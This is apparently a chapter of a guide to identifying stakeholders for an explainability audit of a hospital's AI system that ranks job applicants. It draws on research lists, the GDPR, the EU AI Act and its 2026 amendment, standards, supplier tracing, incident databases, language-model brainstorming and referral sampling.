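Langer and colleagues doubt that their five classes are exhaustive because the research behind them comes mainly from computer science. Their table of desiderata gives some idea of the slant. Apart from security, which they assign to everyone, they link 13 desiderata to users and only three to affected parties.

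*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg et al., 2026) applies the five classes to a hospital system that is still under development. The system predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, to help staff decide whom they can move to another ward. The paper lists researchers and engineers as developers, hospital management as deployer, clinicians as users, patients as affected parties and the competent authorities as regulators.

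The list has gaps. It has no entry for data-subjects, here the patients treated between 2017 and 2024 whose records the system learned from, although data-subjects are one of the six roles of Tomsett and colleagues. It also leaves out the staff of the ward that receives the patient. Nor does an entry for a class mean that anyone consulted its members. Clinicians and machine-learning researchers took part in the workshop on requirements, and the follow-up interviews were with clinicians, so the patients' entry, "correctness, fairness", seems to record what other people think patients want.

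Hummel and colleagues themselves noticed that the single regulator class covers several bodies, and that affected parties matter both as individuals and as a collective. The second point applies to the job applicants. The nurse needs to know how the system treated one diploma, but nurses trained abroad, as a group, need to know whether it regularly marks such diplomas down, which they can't learn from an explanation of a single rejection.

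With these gaps in mind, the auditor can merge the lists into a first draft:

| Relation to the system | At the hospital | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Build it | The vendor's engineers | All four original lists |
| Work with its outputs | Recruiters, and ward managers who choose from a shortlist | All four, with executors from Tomsett and colleagues |
| Decide to use it | Hospital management, the head of personnel, the procurement officer | Langer and colleagues, Hoffman and colleagues |
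| Feel its effects | Rejected and successful applicants, and parents of trainees under 18 | Langer and colleagues, Hoffman and colleagues |
| Supplied its training data | People whose earlier applications the vendor used | Tomsett and colleagues |
| Pass explanations on | Staff who answer applicants' calls, the legal department, whoever trains the recruiters | Balayn and colleagues, Hoffman and colleagues |
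| Check it | Regulators, certifiers, verification bodies | Langer and colleagues, Rebstadt and colleagues, Dehghani |
| Speak from outside | The nursing association, anti-discrimination groups, journalists | Rebstadt and colleagues, Dehghani, Preece and colleagues |

The draft list is deliberately too long, so the auditor now applies the working rule to each entry. The auditor can probably remove journalists, because the system doesn't seriously affect their lives. The ward managers stay on the list because they make decisions that depend on the ranking and could question a shortlist if they knew how it was produced. The auditor should not show interviewees the draft, because seeing it may change their answers.

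At least three groups would not have come from any of these lists, including nurses trained abroad and people who never apply because software will rank them. The lists define affected people by a decision about them, and nobody has made a decision about people who never apply. Nurses trained abroad fall under "affected parties" but are not listed as a separate group, so an auditor who fills that class with a dozen applicants may well interview only people with local diplomas and consider the class covered.

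Insurers are also absent. The company that insures the hospital against discrimination claims may want to know how the ranking works before it sets a premium. That commercial interest wouldn't satisfy the working rule, just as the neighbouring hospital's didn't. The insurer would satisfy it if the policy made cover depend on how recruiters use the ranking, because the insurer would then help oversee the system. The auditor can check this by reading the policy.

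## Groups and explanations that laws and standards require

The working rule keeps any group with a legal right to an explanation on the list, so the auditor has to check each law that applies to the system for duties to inform somebody. For each duty, the auditor records who owes the information, who receives it, what it has to contain, what triggers the duty and when it starts to apply. The recipient and the content can go directly onto the list of stakeholders and desiderata as a pair. The auditor uses the other entries to determine whether the hospital would be breaking the law if its explanations didn't give that recipient the required content.

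The auditor needs the current text of the EU's AI Act, because the EU amended it in July 2026 and older guides give dates that are now wrong. The official version of the amendment is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions in colour.

### What data protection law gives applicants

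The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives rights to the "data subject", the person the data are about, and puts duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For job applications, the hospital is the controller.

Article 15 entitles every data subject to learn whether an organisation is processing their data, and to get a copy. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) that this right exists so that people can check that their data are correct and have errors fixed. The nurse with the foreign diploma could therefore ask for the data, see that the system had recorded no diploma, and demand a correction. This right already applies and doesn't depend on any rule about AI. But the nurse would have to suspect a mistake before asking, and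 the copy might not show how much the missing diploma had counted.

The GDPR demands more when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. The controller must tell people that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide this information unprompted, and Article 15 gives people the right to request it. Article 22 adds safeguards for most of the cases in which such decisions are permitted, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

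Even if the hospital says, as it probably would, that its recruiters make the decisions, its ranking may still count as an automated decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*. Similarly, if recruiters invite the top twenty applicants for a post and never open the other files, the ranking in effect determines who is rejected. The analogy isn't exact, because in *SCHUFA* one firm produced the score and another used it, whereas the hospital runs the ranking itself. Still, the auditor should find out how often recruiters invite somebody from outside the top twenty and how long they spend on each file, because those figures largely determine whether applicants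 have a right to an explanation under the GDPR.

### What the Court said an explanation must contain

In the case behind the 2025 ruling, an Austrian operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated the customer's finances as too weak. The firm disclosed little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that heard the case, the information it did disclose suggested that the customer was in fact creditworthy.

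An expert appointed by that court thought the firm had to give the customer the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after, calculated by the same rule, so that the customer could check this information.

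The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula on its own nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let people understand which of their data went into the decision and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the controller used them. The controller can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. If the controller thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

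The judges also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to explain to the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

The hospital's rejection text fails this standard because it refers to better-matched candidates without identifying any of the applicant's data. The recruiters' list of factors would come closer, but an applicant may not understand it. A sentence such as "with a recognised nursing diploma, your application would have ranked 14th instead of 212th" might well be enough, and it would show the nurse the error.

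An auditor shouldn't accept every explanation that correctly states what would have changed the result. The bank correctly told a woman that a higher income would have got her the loan, but didn't mention that she would also have got it if she were a man. The ruling requires an explanation of the principles *actually applied*, so the auditor should check whether the explanation leaves out a factor that mattered as much as the one it mentions.

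Article 12 also requires clear and plain language, especially for information addressed to a child. If the hospital recruits trainees under 18, the auditor should test the text on them as well as on their parents.

### Whom the AI Act names

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data. The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, and most of its duties fall on a chain of organisations, from the "provider", who develops the system or has it developed, to the "deployer", who uses it. Hummel and colleagues point out that the Act regulates these organisations but barely addresses the individuals who work with the system. In the hospital case, the vendor is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer. The ranking system is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes employment.

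A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. If the hospital has the model retrained on its own past appointments, that might count as a substantial modification. If so, the hospital would owe the explanations that the vendor used to owe, and the vendor would have to tell the hospital about known limitations.

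**Deployers.** Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make the system's operation clear enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The hospital, as the deployer, must therefore receive explanations, and the auditor should read what the provider supplied.

**Human overseers.** Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and Hummel and colleagues note that overseers must understand how relevant the inputs and outputs are to the task. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article benefits a recruiter who hasn't been assigned this role. The auditor should ask for the names of the assigned overseers, since the hospital may have assigned only the head of personnel, who never looks at individual rankings.

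Staff who aren't overseers have a weaker claim under Article 4. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of people who operate and use their systems, and must consider the people on whom the systems are used. The amended article doesn't require providers and deployers to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

**Workers and their representatives.** Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. This duty covers a ward nurse who applies for promotion, but not an outside applicant, who isn't yet a worker. It might also cover recruiters if the hospital uses the system's records to check how fast they work or how often they overrule it. None of the merged research lists had a separate entry for works councils, which represent employees in many EU countries.

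**People subject to decisions.** Deployers must tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Because it includes systems that only help, this duty, unlike the GDPR's, clearly applies even if a recruiter makes the final decision. It also covers successful applicants. But the hospital only has to say that it uses the system, which gives the nurse no information about the diploma.

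Article 86 of the Act gives affected people a right to an explanation. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, calls it the only right the Act gives them. It covers most Annex III systems and applies when a deployer uses a system's output as the basis for a decision with certain significant effects. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision process and the main elements of the decision. In the nurse's case, the hospital would have to say that it used a ranking, what the recruiter did with it, and that the application counted as having no diploma.

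### The impact assessment as a list of stakeholders

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the stakeholder identification that an auditor does. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess its effects on fundamental rights. As part of this, they must identify "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and describe the specific risks of harm to each. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

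If the hospital has written such an assessment, the auditor should compare its categories with the draft list. But the article doesn't require a particular level of detail, so a category as broad as "applicants" might be enough. None of the elements it lists requires the hospital to talk to anyone in those categories. In similar cases, the hospital may also rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, and a provider that sells recruitment software to all kinds of employers is unlikely to have considered foreign nursing diplomas.

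### When the duties start

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27. According to EUR-Lex, the legislators did this because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. For Annex III systems such as the hospital's, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) gives lifts and medical devices as examples. The transparency rules that started in August 2026 cover things like chatbots and synthetic content, not rankings of applicants.

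The hospital may have even longer, because a high-risk system already on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so a hospital that bought an unchanged product in 2029 could also benefit. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The auditor should ask a lawyer whether a public hospital group is a "public authority" and therefore bound by this deadline. If it isn't, an unchanged system might stay outside the Act indefinitely.

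The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The article isn't in the postponed sections, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, those provisions include the right to an explanation. But the right only covers high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed. The exemption for existing systems could also prevent the right from applying. An auditor shouldn't report a breach of Article 86 without a legal opinion.

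The table sets out the EU rules for the hospital. The dates for the AI Act ignore the exemption for existing systems.

| Group | What it must receive | Who owes it | Source | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, and people whose earlier applications are still on file | On request, confirmation that their data are in use, and a copy | The hospital, or the vendor for data it controls | GDPR, Article 15 | 2018 |
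| Applicants, if the ranking in effect decides | The logic involved and the consequences, in plain language | The hospital | GDPR, Articles 12 to 15 | 2018 |
| Staff who operate or use the system | Support for their AI literacy | The hospital and the vendor, each for its own staff | AI Act, Article 4 | February 2025, amended July 2026 |
| The hospital as deployer | Information that lets it interpret the ranking | The vendor | AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 |
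| Recruiters assigned to oversight | A system they can understand and oversee | The vendor | AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Recruiters assigned to oversight | Training, authority and support | The hospital | AI Act, Article 26(2) | 2 December 2027 |
| Affected employees and their representatives | Notice before the system goes into use | The hospital | AI Act, Article 26(7) | 2 December 2027 |
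| All ranked applicants | Notice that the hospital uses the system | The hospital | AI Act, Article 26(11) | 2 December 2027 |
| Market surveillance authority | Results of the impact assessment | The hospital | AI Act, Article 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rejected applicants | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The hospital | AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear |
| Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality body | Access to documents they need for their mandate | The market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 77 | 2 August 2026 |

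For now, a rejected applicant's claim to an explanation rests mostly on the GDPR, so it depends mostly on how much of the decision the recruiters really make. The auditor can still use the later rows, as long as the audit report separates duties that bind the hospital today from those that will apply later.

### A contrasting rule for credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. These requirements apply whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Regulation B also expressly bars the lender from saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, an empty answer much like the hospital's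 sentence about better-matched candidates.

In other respects the American rule requires less. The lender has to name a reason, such as length of employment, but doesn't have to explain how it counted against the applicant. When two people apply together, the lender has to notify only one of them, so someone affected by the decision may not receive a notice even though notices are automatic.

### What the standards add

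Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they can suggest groups and degrees of explanation that the law doesn't mention.

IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, distinguishes two lay groups (users and the general public, including bystanders) and three expert groups (safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses). Investigators and expert witnesses are useful additions because they need records of what the system did at the time. If the nurse sues two years later, an explanation from an updated version of the model will be little help to the court.

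For users, its five levels of transparency run roughly as follows:

1. The user gets a manual with the principles of operation and typical scenarios.
2. The user gets interactive training material.
3. The user can ask why the system has just done something and gets a short answer at once.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

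The hospital's factor lists are close to level 3. Recruiters would need level 4 to find out how correcting a misread diploma would affect an application. The standard is convenient for an audit because it can be used both to set a target level for each group and to assess an existing system. However, a recruiter with eighty files to read may not want continuous explanation. A rejected applicant also fits badly into the standard's groups. The applicant doesn't use the system but is more than a bystander, a category that suits people near a delivery robot better than people being ranked.

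ISO/IEC TS 6254, the 2025 document on methods for achieving explainability objectives, lists academia, industry, policy makers and end users among the stakeholders, though the list isn't meant to be complete. These groups are too broad to help the auditor find anyone new at the hospital, so the document is more useful once the auditor knows what people need.

ISO/IEC 42005, also from 2025, gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems on individuals, groups and society. It recommends that the organisation document the interested parties, and it separates those directly affected from other relevant parties. This works better than the AI Act's phrase about affected categories because it makes the assessor look beyond the people the system ranks.

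The most explicit instructions come from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU. In November 2024, its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that isn't legally binding. One of its four parts is a process for engaging stakeholders, which starts with an analysis of who may be affected and pays particular attention to vulnerable people. The assessors also reflect on how their own background and role may limit what they see. The hospital's auditor, for example, might acknowledge that nobody on the team has ever applied for a job with a foreign qualification.

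### Groups without a claim of their own

Even if the hospital complied with every row of the table, people who never apply because software will rank them would get no explanation. The hospital holds no data about them and uses no system on them, so neither the GDPR nor the Article 26 notice covers them. The impact assessment could name them as a group likely to be affected, but the hospital sends the results to an authority. The paragraph in the job advertisement would help them, but it is optional.

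Nurses trained abroad each have individual rights, but none has a right to learn whether the system marks down foreign diplomas in general. A nurse would need other people's results to see such a pattern, and under the Court's ruling, protected data of that kind go first to an authority or a court. An equality body could request documents under Article 77, although many of the relevant ones are not required to exist until December 2027. The equality body still belongs on the auditor's list because it is one of the few parties that could investigate the pattern for the whole group.

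Some of the hospital's own staff are also poorly covered. A ward manager who picks from a shortlist has no right to know how the ranking produced the shortlist, unless the hospital has assigned that manager to oversight. The employee who answers calls from rejected applicants doesn't operate the system, so even the duty to support AI literacy may not apply. Nobody has to give the nursing association anything unless it also represents the hospital's employees.

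## Tracing the system, its suppliers and past harms to find missing groups

Laws and research lists describe AI systems in general, so they can't cover groups that exist only because of how one system works. An auditor can look for those groups by tracing the system through documents that the hospital and the vendor already have. The auditor follows three paths: the data from its source to the output, the decision from the output to its consequences, and the supply chain from the makers of the model to the hospital. At each point on a path, the auditor asks who acts, who supplies something, who is affected by the result and who is accountable for it. This procedure combines several existing methods and has no track record in audits as a whole.

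### From the application form to the ward

Suppose the auditor obtains the contract, the vendor's technical documentation, the hospital's register of the personal data it processes and the log of one finished recruitment. These show that the vendor relies on another company's software to turn CVs into data fields. They also show that the vendor trained the ranking model on personnel records from earlier customers, and counted people as good hires if they stayed for more than two years and their managers appraised them well. The auditor then follows one application for a nursing post:

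| Step | Who acts | Who supplies something | Who bears the result | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant sends a CV and references | The applicant | Referees | The applicant | The hospital |
| Software turns the CV into data fields | The CV-reading company | Whoever compiled its list of known diplomas | Nurses trained abroad | The vendor, which chose the company |
| The vendor trains the model | The vendor's engineers | Past employees of other hospitals, and the managers who appraised them | Applicants whose careers look different | The vendor |
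| The system ranks the applications | Hospital IT staff, who enter the requirements of the post | The ward manager, who wrote them | All applicants | Hospital management and the vendor |
| Recruiters choose whom to invite | Recruiters | The head of personnel, who told them to invite the top twenty | Applicants in twenty-first place and below | The head of personnel |
| The ward fills the post, or doesn't | The ward manager | A temporary staffing agency | Nurses already on the ward, and patients | Hospital management |

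Several of these groups weren't on the draft list, so the auditor applies the working rule to each of them.

Referees belong on the list of stakeholders because their names and opinions are personal data, and they can ask for a copy under Article 15 of the GDPR. That is their only need here, since they have little at stake if the software misreads a letter. The harm falls on the applicant. If the trace shows that the software scores reference letters, applicants may also want to know whether a letter counted against them.

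The draft list already included people whose earlier applications the vendor used, but personnel records reveal more about a person than applications do. Past employees of other hospitals may not know that their appraisals trained a commercial product. They would need to know what the vendor used so that they could object. Their records may also have skewed the ranking. Someone who left after a year to look after a child counts as a bad hire, so the model may have learned to mark down applicants with similar careers.

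When a post stays empty, nurses already on the ward cover the extra shifts, which can be a serious burden. The factors behind an individual ranking are no more useful to them than to the patients. But they stay on the list because they know what the job takes, and could point out a wrong or outdated requirement if they had a plain statement of the system's requirements. The staffing agency comes off the list because the ranking affects its business only slightly.

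The last row of the table goes beyond the software. Ziems and colleagues do the same for a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes, moving from patients to families, insurers and hospital administrators. An auditor can usually stop following a path once no one at a step meets the working rule, because the effects on each person tend to weaken from there.

### Why the auditor needs documents as well as interviews

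Asking the people who know the system how it works would be quicker than tracing it. Karper, Tamburri and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works in *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough*. A multinational energy company wanted to replace its ageing software for checking and reporting emissions data. The researchers identified and interviewed 14 stakeholders, then sorted their answers into 40 themes. After a workshop with three rounds of discussion, they turned the themes into 105 requirements for the new system. They then asked stakeholders whether they understood each requirement, whether it met a need of theirs, and whether the old software already met it.

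They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement was 0.94 on whether people understood the requirements and 0.90 on whether they needed them, but only 0.45 on what the old software already did. The answers about the old software were not unanimous for any requirement, and they supported a majority view for only half of the requirements.

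Karper and colleagues partly blame their interviews, which focused on what people wanted from the new system. They recommend asking about the existing system separately and checking the answers against logs, reports and documentation. They studied one system in one company and couldn't check who was right, because there was little evidence about the old software besides people's memories. But if the people who use, manage and maintain a system disagree this much about what it does, the hospital's auditor shouldn't base the trace on a conversation with recruiters.

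The study also shows how a stakeholder list can omit groups outside the organisation. The researchers started with the responsibilities inside one team, then added four technical roles from outside it after talking to the team's management. The team's reports go to plant operators and government bodies, among others, but neither group is among the 14 stakeholders. Tracing the output to its recipients would have identified both. When the Swedish users didn't rate the requirements by the deadline, the researchers assumed that ratings from those users' colleagues represented them well enough.

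Klotins, Boeva and colleagues (2023), in *A Method for Identification and Ranking of Requirements Sources*, describe two habits that probably contribute to such gaps. One person often draws up the list alone, and companies with too much information tend to consult whichever sources are easiest to reach. Their method treats documents and usage data as sources alongside people. The hospital's access log, for example, might contain a user account that nobody mentioned, belonging to an outside firm that helps with shortlists every summer. Klotins and colleagues also prefer to collect each analyst's view separately, because powerful members may dictate a group's conclusion. Two auditors could each fill in the table separately before comparing their versions.

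### The suppliers behind the vendor

The hospital has a contract with the vendor and probably knows little about the companies behind it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, analysed such supply chains using existing datasets and companies' product information. They distinguish six roles:

- infrastructure providers, which supply chips, data centres and cloud services
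- data providers
- model providers
- intermediaries, which do jobs such as labelling data, adapting models or monitoring them
- user-facing companies, which sell the finished product
- users and consumers

In their invented hospital example, a records platform connects two AI products from different companies. One transcribes what doctors dictate, and the other estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it less accurate for certain medical terms spoken with particular accents. The sepsis estimates, which depend on the records, become unreliable, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. Its maker may not know that the transcription company exists, and the transcription company may not know it caused any damage. Each company can plausibly blame another, so none has to take responsibility for the error.

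Which parties an audit overlooks depends on who owns the components. A firm that owns the whole chain knows all the components but has little reason to show them to outsiders, while independent companies may not know about each other. A hospital that switched sepsis products might even get the same fault again, because the new product could rely on the same transcription. The records platform deals with everyone, so it may be the only party able to see both the update and its effects.

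A chain like this creates a problem for explanations that the auditor could easily miss. Hopkins and colleagues ask whether an output from several AI systems needs a combined explanation or only an explanation of the last model, and they find few standards on the question. The misread diploma shows why explaining only the last model isn't enough. The CV-reading software doesn't recognise the diploma and leaves the field empty. The ranking model then marks the application down, and the recruiter sees "no nursing diploma" in the list of factors. This explanation would pass a technical test of the ranking model because it faithfully describes what that model did, even though the mistake happened earlier, in another company's software.

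The CV-reading company therefore belongs on the auditor's list, although it has no contract with the hospital. It built part of the system, and it can't correct its list of diplomas unless somebody tells it how an empty field affects an application. Recruiters also need to see the original line of the CV next to the field the software made from it, which they might not have mentioned. To find other such suppliers, the auditor can ask the vendor for a list of all outside components, with the maker of each, the date of its last update and the people who are told about updates.

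The analysis by Hopkins and colleagues is conceptual, with no interviews, and covers companies in much more detail than the people affected. It leaves out regulators because it treats them as outside the supply chain. In the hospital example, doctors and patients share a category with the hospital, and doctors whose accents the software misunderstands have no category of their own. An auditor who only traced suppliers would miss these doctors, along with the nurses trained abroad, who are in much the same position.

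### What incident records add

Incident databases, which collect public reports of harm involving AI, give some idea of who suffers when similar systems go wrong. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) studies 499 incidents from two such databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. It includes only incidents in which generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video, was at fault.

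Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded up to two kinds of harm, up to two groups harmed, and every contributing failure. If a report didn't make clear whether any harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case.

They divided the people and organisations harmed into those who interact with the system directly and intentionally, and those who don't. The interacting groups are individual users, organisations that use the system, and its developers or deployers. The others are individuals and organisations beyond the user, communities, and society as a whole. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that weren't interacting with the system, such as someone whose face appears in a faked video. The failures often lay in how people used the technology:

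| Where the failure arose | Count | Most frequent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56), ignoring the norms of the context (36) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86), poor training data (25) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), too little openness about what the model can do (3) |

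The counts add up to more than 499 because one incident can involve several failures.

The hospital's auditor shouldn't assume that a ranking system also mostly harms people who don't interact with it. Li and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 study by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, which found that the vast majority of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible, given how many of their cases are deepfakes. But the earlier study also used language models to classify incidents, and it isn't obvious who counts as interacting with a system. A job applicant who fills in a form that software then ranks could be classified either way.

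The records also leave out many incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and create a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, the database would contain one in 64. Sudden, dramatic cases with vocal English-speaking victims are the most likely to get through.

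The nurse's rejection would probably fail the first filter, because the text about better-matched candidates gives no hint of a mistake. This is a particular problem for an explainability audit. Li and colleagues found only three incidents involving too little openness about a model's capabilities or limits, but people who get a poor explanation often can't tell that anything went wrong.

Other studies of incidents report similar distortions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media, and that a single prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on one incident, so the number of reports is a poor measure of public attention. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, the databases probably under-record harm to less visible groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026)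 examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found none in which a child gave their own account, because all the accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms.

The auditor can still learn from incident records by reading them for roles and ignoring the frequencies. For each incident involving recruitment or ranking, the auditor lists everyone involved and asks who holds the same position at the hospital. Incidents from other fields can help too. Li and colleagues describe magazines that closed their online submission portals after a flood of AI-written manuscripts, and they mention that the same could happen to job application portals. At the hospital, the people affected might be applicants who write their own letters and drop down the ranking because the system ranks AI-written phrasing higher. The auditor has already identified the class these applicants belong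 to, but not their need for an explanation.

The hospital's own records and the public databases have different gaps, so the auditor should read both. Complaints, support tickets and records of recruiters overruling the ranking will reveal small errors that no newspaper would report. A run of overruled rankings for nurses from the same country would strongly suggest that those nurses are a group the audit should consider.

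### Asking a language model for candidates

A language model can propose groups in seconds, and researchers have tried several ways of asking. In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, Ofsa and Topcu (2025) began with the words "Within the scope of Systems Engineering" and then described a NASA problem, a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. For *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o for the top three users with a high stake, the top three people affected and the top three people indirectly affected. Asking for the top three is a poor choice for an auditor, who already has the obvious groups.

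Ofsa and Topcu compared 25 answers from ChatGPT-3.5 with their own reference list of 12 stakeholders. On average, an answer included about seven of the 12, but only two appeared in all 25 answers. The model did well on people and organisations one could talk to, but poorly on external systems and the environment. The researchers counted very specific answers as faults, such as one NASA research programme where they wanted "mission operations". An auditor would often prefer the specific answer, because every list already includes "applicants" but not "nurses trained abroad".

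A prompt can also include a worked example. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) gave GPT-4 the example of a bank that screens loan applications and listed nine stakeholders, including the applicants, other banks, the applicants' families and friends, and applicants who identify as women. They then asked GPT-4 to name the stakeholders of a system that screens candidates for job interviews, both active ones, who shape the system, and passive ones, who are only affected by it.

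GPT-4 named 13 groups. Eight correspond closely to the example, with "other banks" changed to other companies in the industry. The other five are executives, in-house data scientists, hiring managers, regulators, and unions or advocacy groups. The list omits referees, past employees, suppliers behind the vendor, and people who decide not to apply. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to write a scenario about a biased hiring system, it described a model trained on data from past employees. GPT-4 could evidently produce that group when asked about bias in the system, though it didn't when asked about stakeholders in general.

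This suggests asking about one step of the trace at a time. The auditor might write: "Software turns CVs into data fields before another model ranks them. Who could lose out at this step without noticing, and why?" It also makes sense to leave out the example list, start each run in a new conversation and combine the answers from several runs. Current models would probably find more groups than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, but repeating the runs is still worthwhile because it costs almost nothing.

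The people who edit the model's answer can narrow it further. Tantalaki and colleagues kept only four of the 13 groups, partly to make their survey manageable: applicants, marginalised applicant groups, developers and the company. They then had 251 students read short scenarios and choose the harms each group would be likely to suffer. For applicants, loss of opportunity was the most frequent answer in four of the five hiring scenarios, which most auditors would expect without a survey. The students were mostly guessing at other people's experience. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the questionnaire but pooled its answers with the students', so we can't tell from the study whether the two differed.

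There is surprisingly little evidence about stereotypes. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), which has groups of language-model agents brainstorm, leaves systematic tests of stereotyping to future work. *DOCKET* (2026) compares models' feedback on proposed US regulations with comments from real people and organisations. In an earlier version of the analysis, labour groups' share of the matches seemed far too high. Labour groups still had 2.75 times their expected share when the researchers shuffled the group labels at random, so the method of calculation had inflated their share. The corrected figures rule out large biases in whose views the models represent, but not biases of a few percent. This is mildly reassuring, but only about groups that submit comments.

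### Suggesting a group and speaking for it

The main reason to use a model to widen the list is that the auditor can reject a bad suggestion in a few minutes with the working rule, while a missing group can cause an audit to pass when it should fail. A model is therefore worth using even if only one in twenty of its suggestions is good. The auditor should mark each suggestion as coming from a model, then look for a document or a person to confirm that the group exists at the hospital.

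An auditor could also have the model play the nurse and interview it about what the nurse needs, but the only way to check the answers is to talk to real nurses, which makes the simulation unnecessary. Some of the answers would be right. A model has presumably been trained on many accounts by people who looked for work abroad, and it may well give a better account of the subject than an auditor who has never done so. But it has never received this hospital's rejection text, so it can't report from experience what a recipient misunderstood. The auditor also chooses the persona, and *DOCKET* found that personas change the stance a model takes. If the prompt describes an angry applicant, the interview will probably produce an angry applicant's needs.

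The brainstorming paper also says that its agents should give people starting ideas before an assessment and must not replace real participation. Its study with people included only young, non-Western users, and no mental health clinicians or social workers.

A simulated interview could still help the auditor rehearse questions and notice, for instance, that "Was the explanation transparent?" means little to someone who has seen only one sentence of it. The simulated answers shouldn't go into the list of needs. If the auditor can't find anyone from a group that a model suggested, the group can stay on the list as unconfirmed, with its needs left blank.

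## Asking stakeholders to name other stakeholders

The people around a system often know of groups that no document mentions. They can also say whether a group that a language model suggested really exists. In referral sampling (also called snowball sampling), the auditor asks the stakeholders already on the list to name others, then asks those people the same question. University of Twente's *Snowball Sampling with Stakeholders* recommends doing this once there is a preliminary list, because stakeholders are good at spotting who is missing from it.

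### How the rounds work

At the hospital, the procedure might look like this:

1. The auditor picks a starting set, say three recruiters, the head of personnel and the vendor's project manager.
2. The auditor asks each of them an open question, such as "Who works with the ranking, decides about it, or has to live with its results?", and then asks about kinds of people they know of but can't name.
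3. The auditor records every recommendation separately: who made it, whom they named, that person's role, the reason, and a score from 1 to 10 for how important the respondent thinks that person is.
4. The auditor contacts the new people and asks them the same question.
5. The auditor stops when a complete round brings up no new role that passes the working rule.

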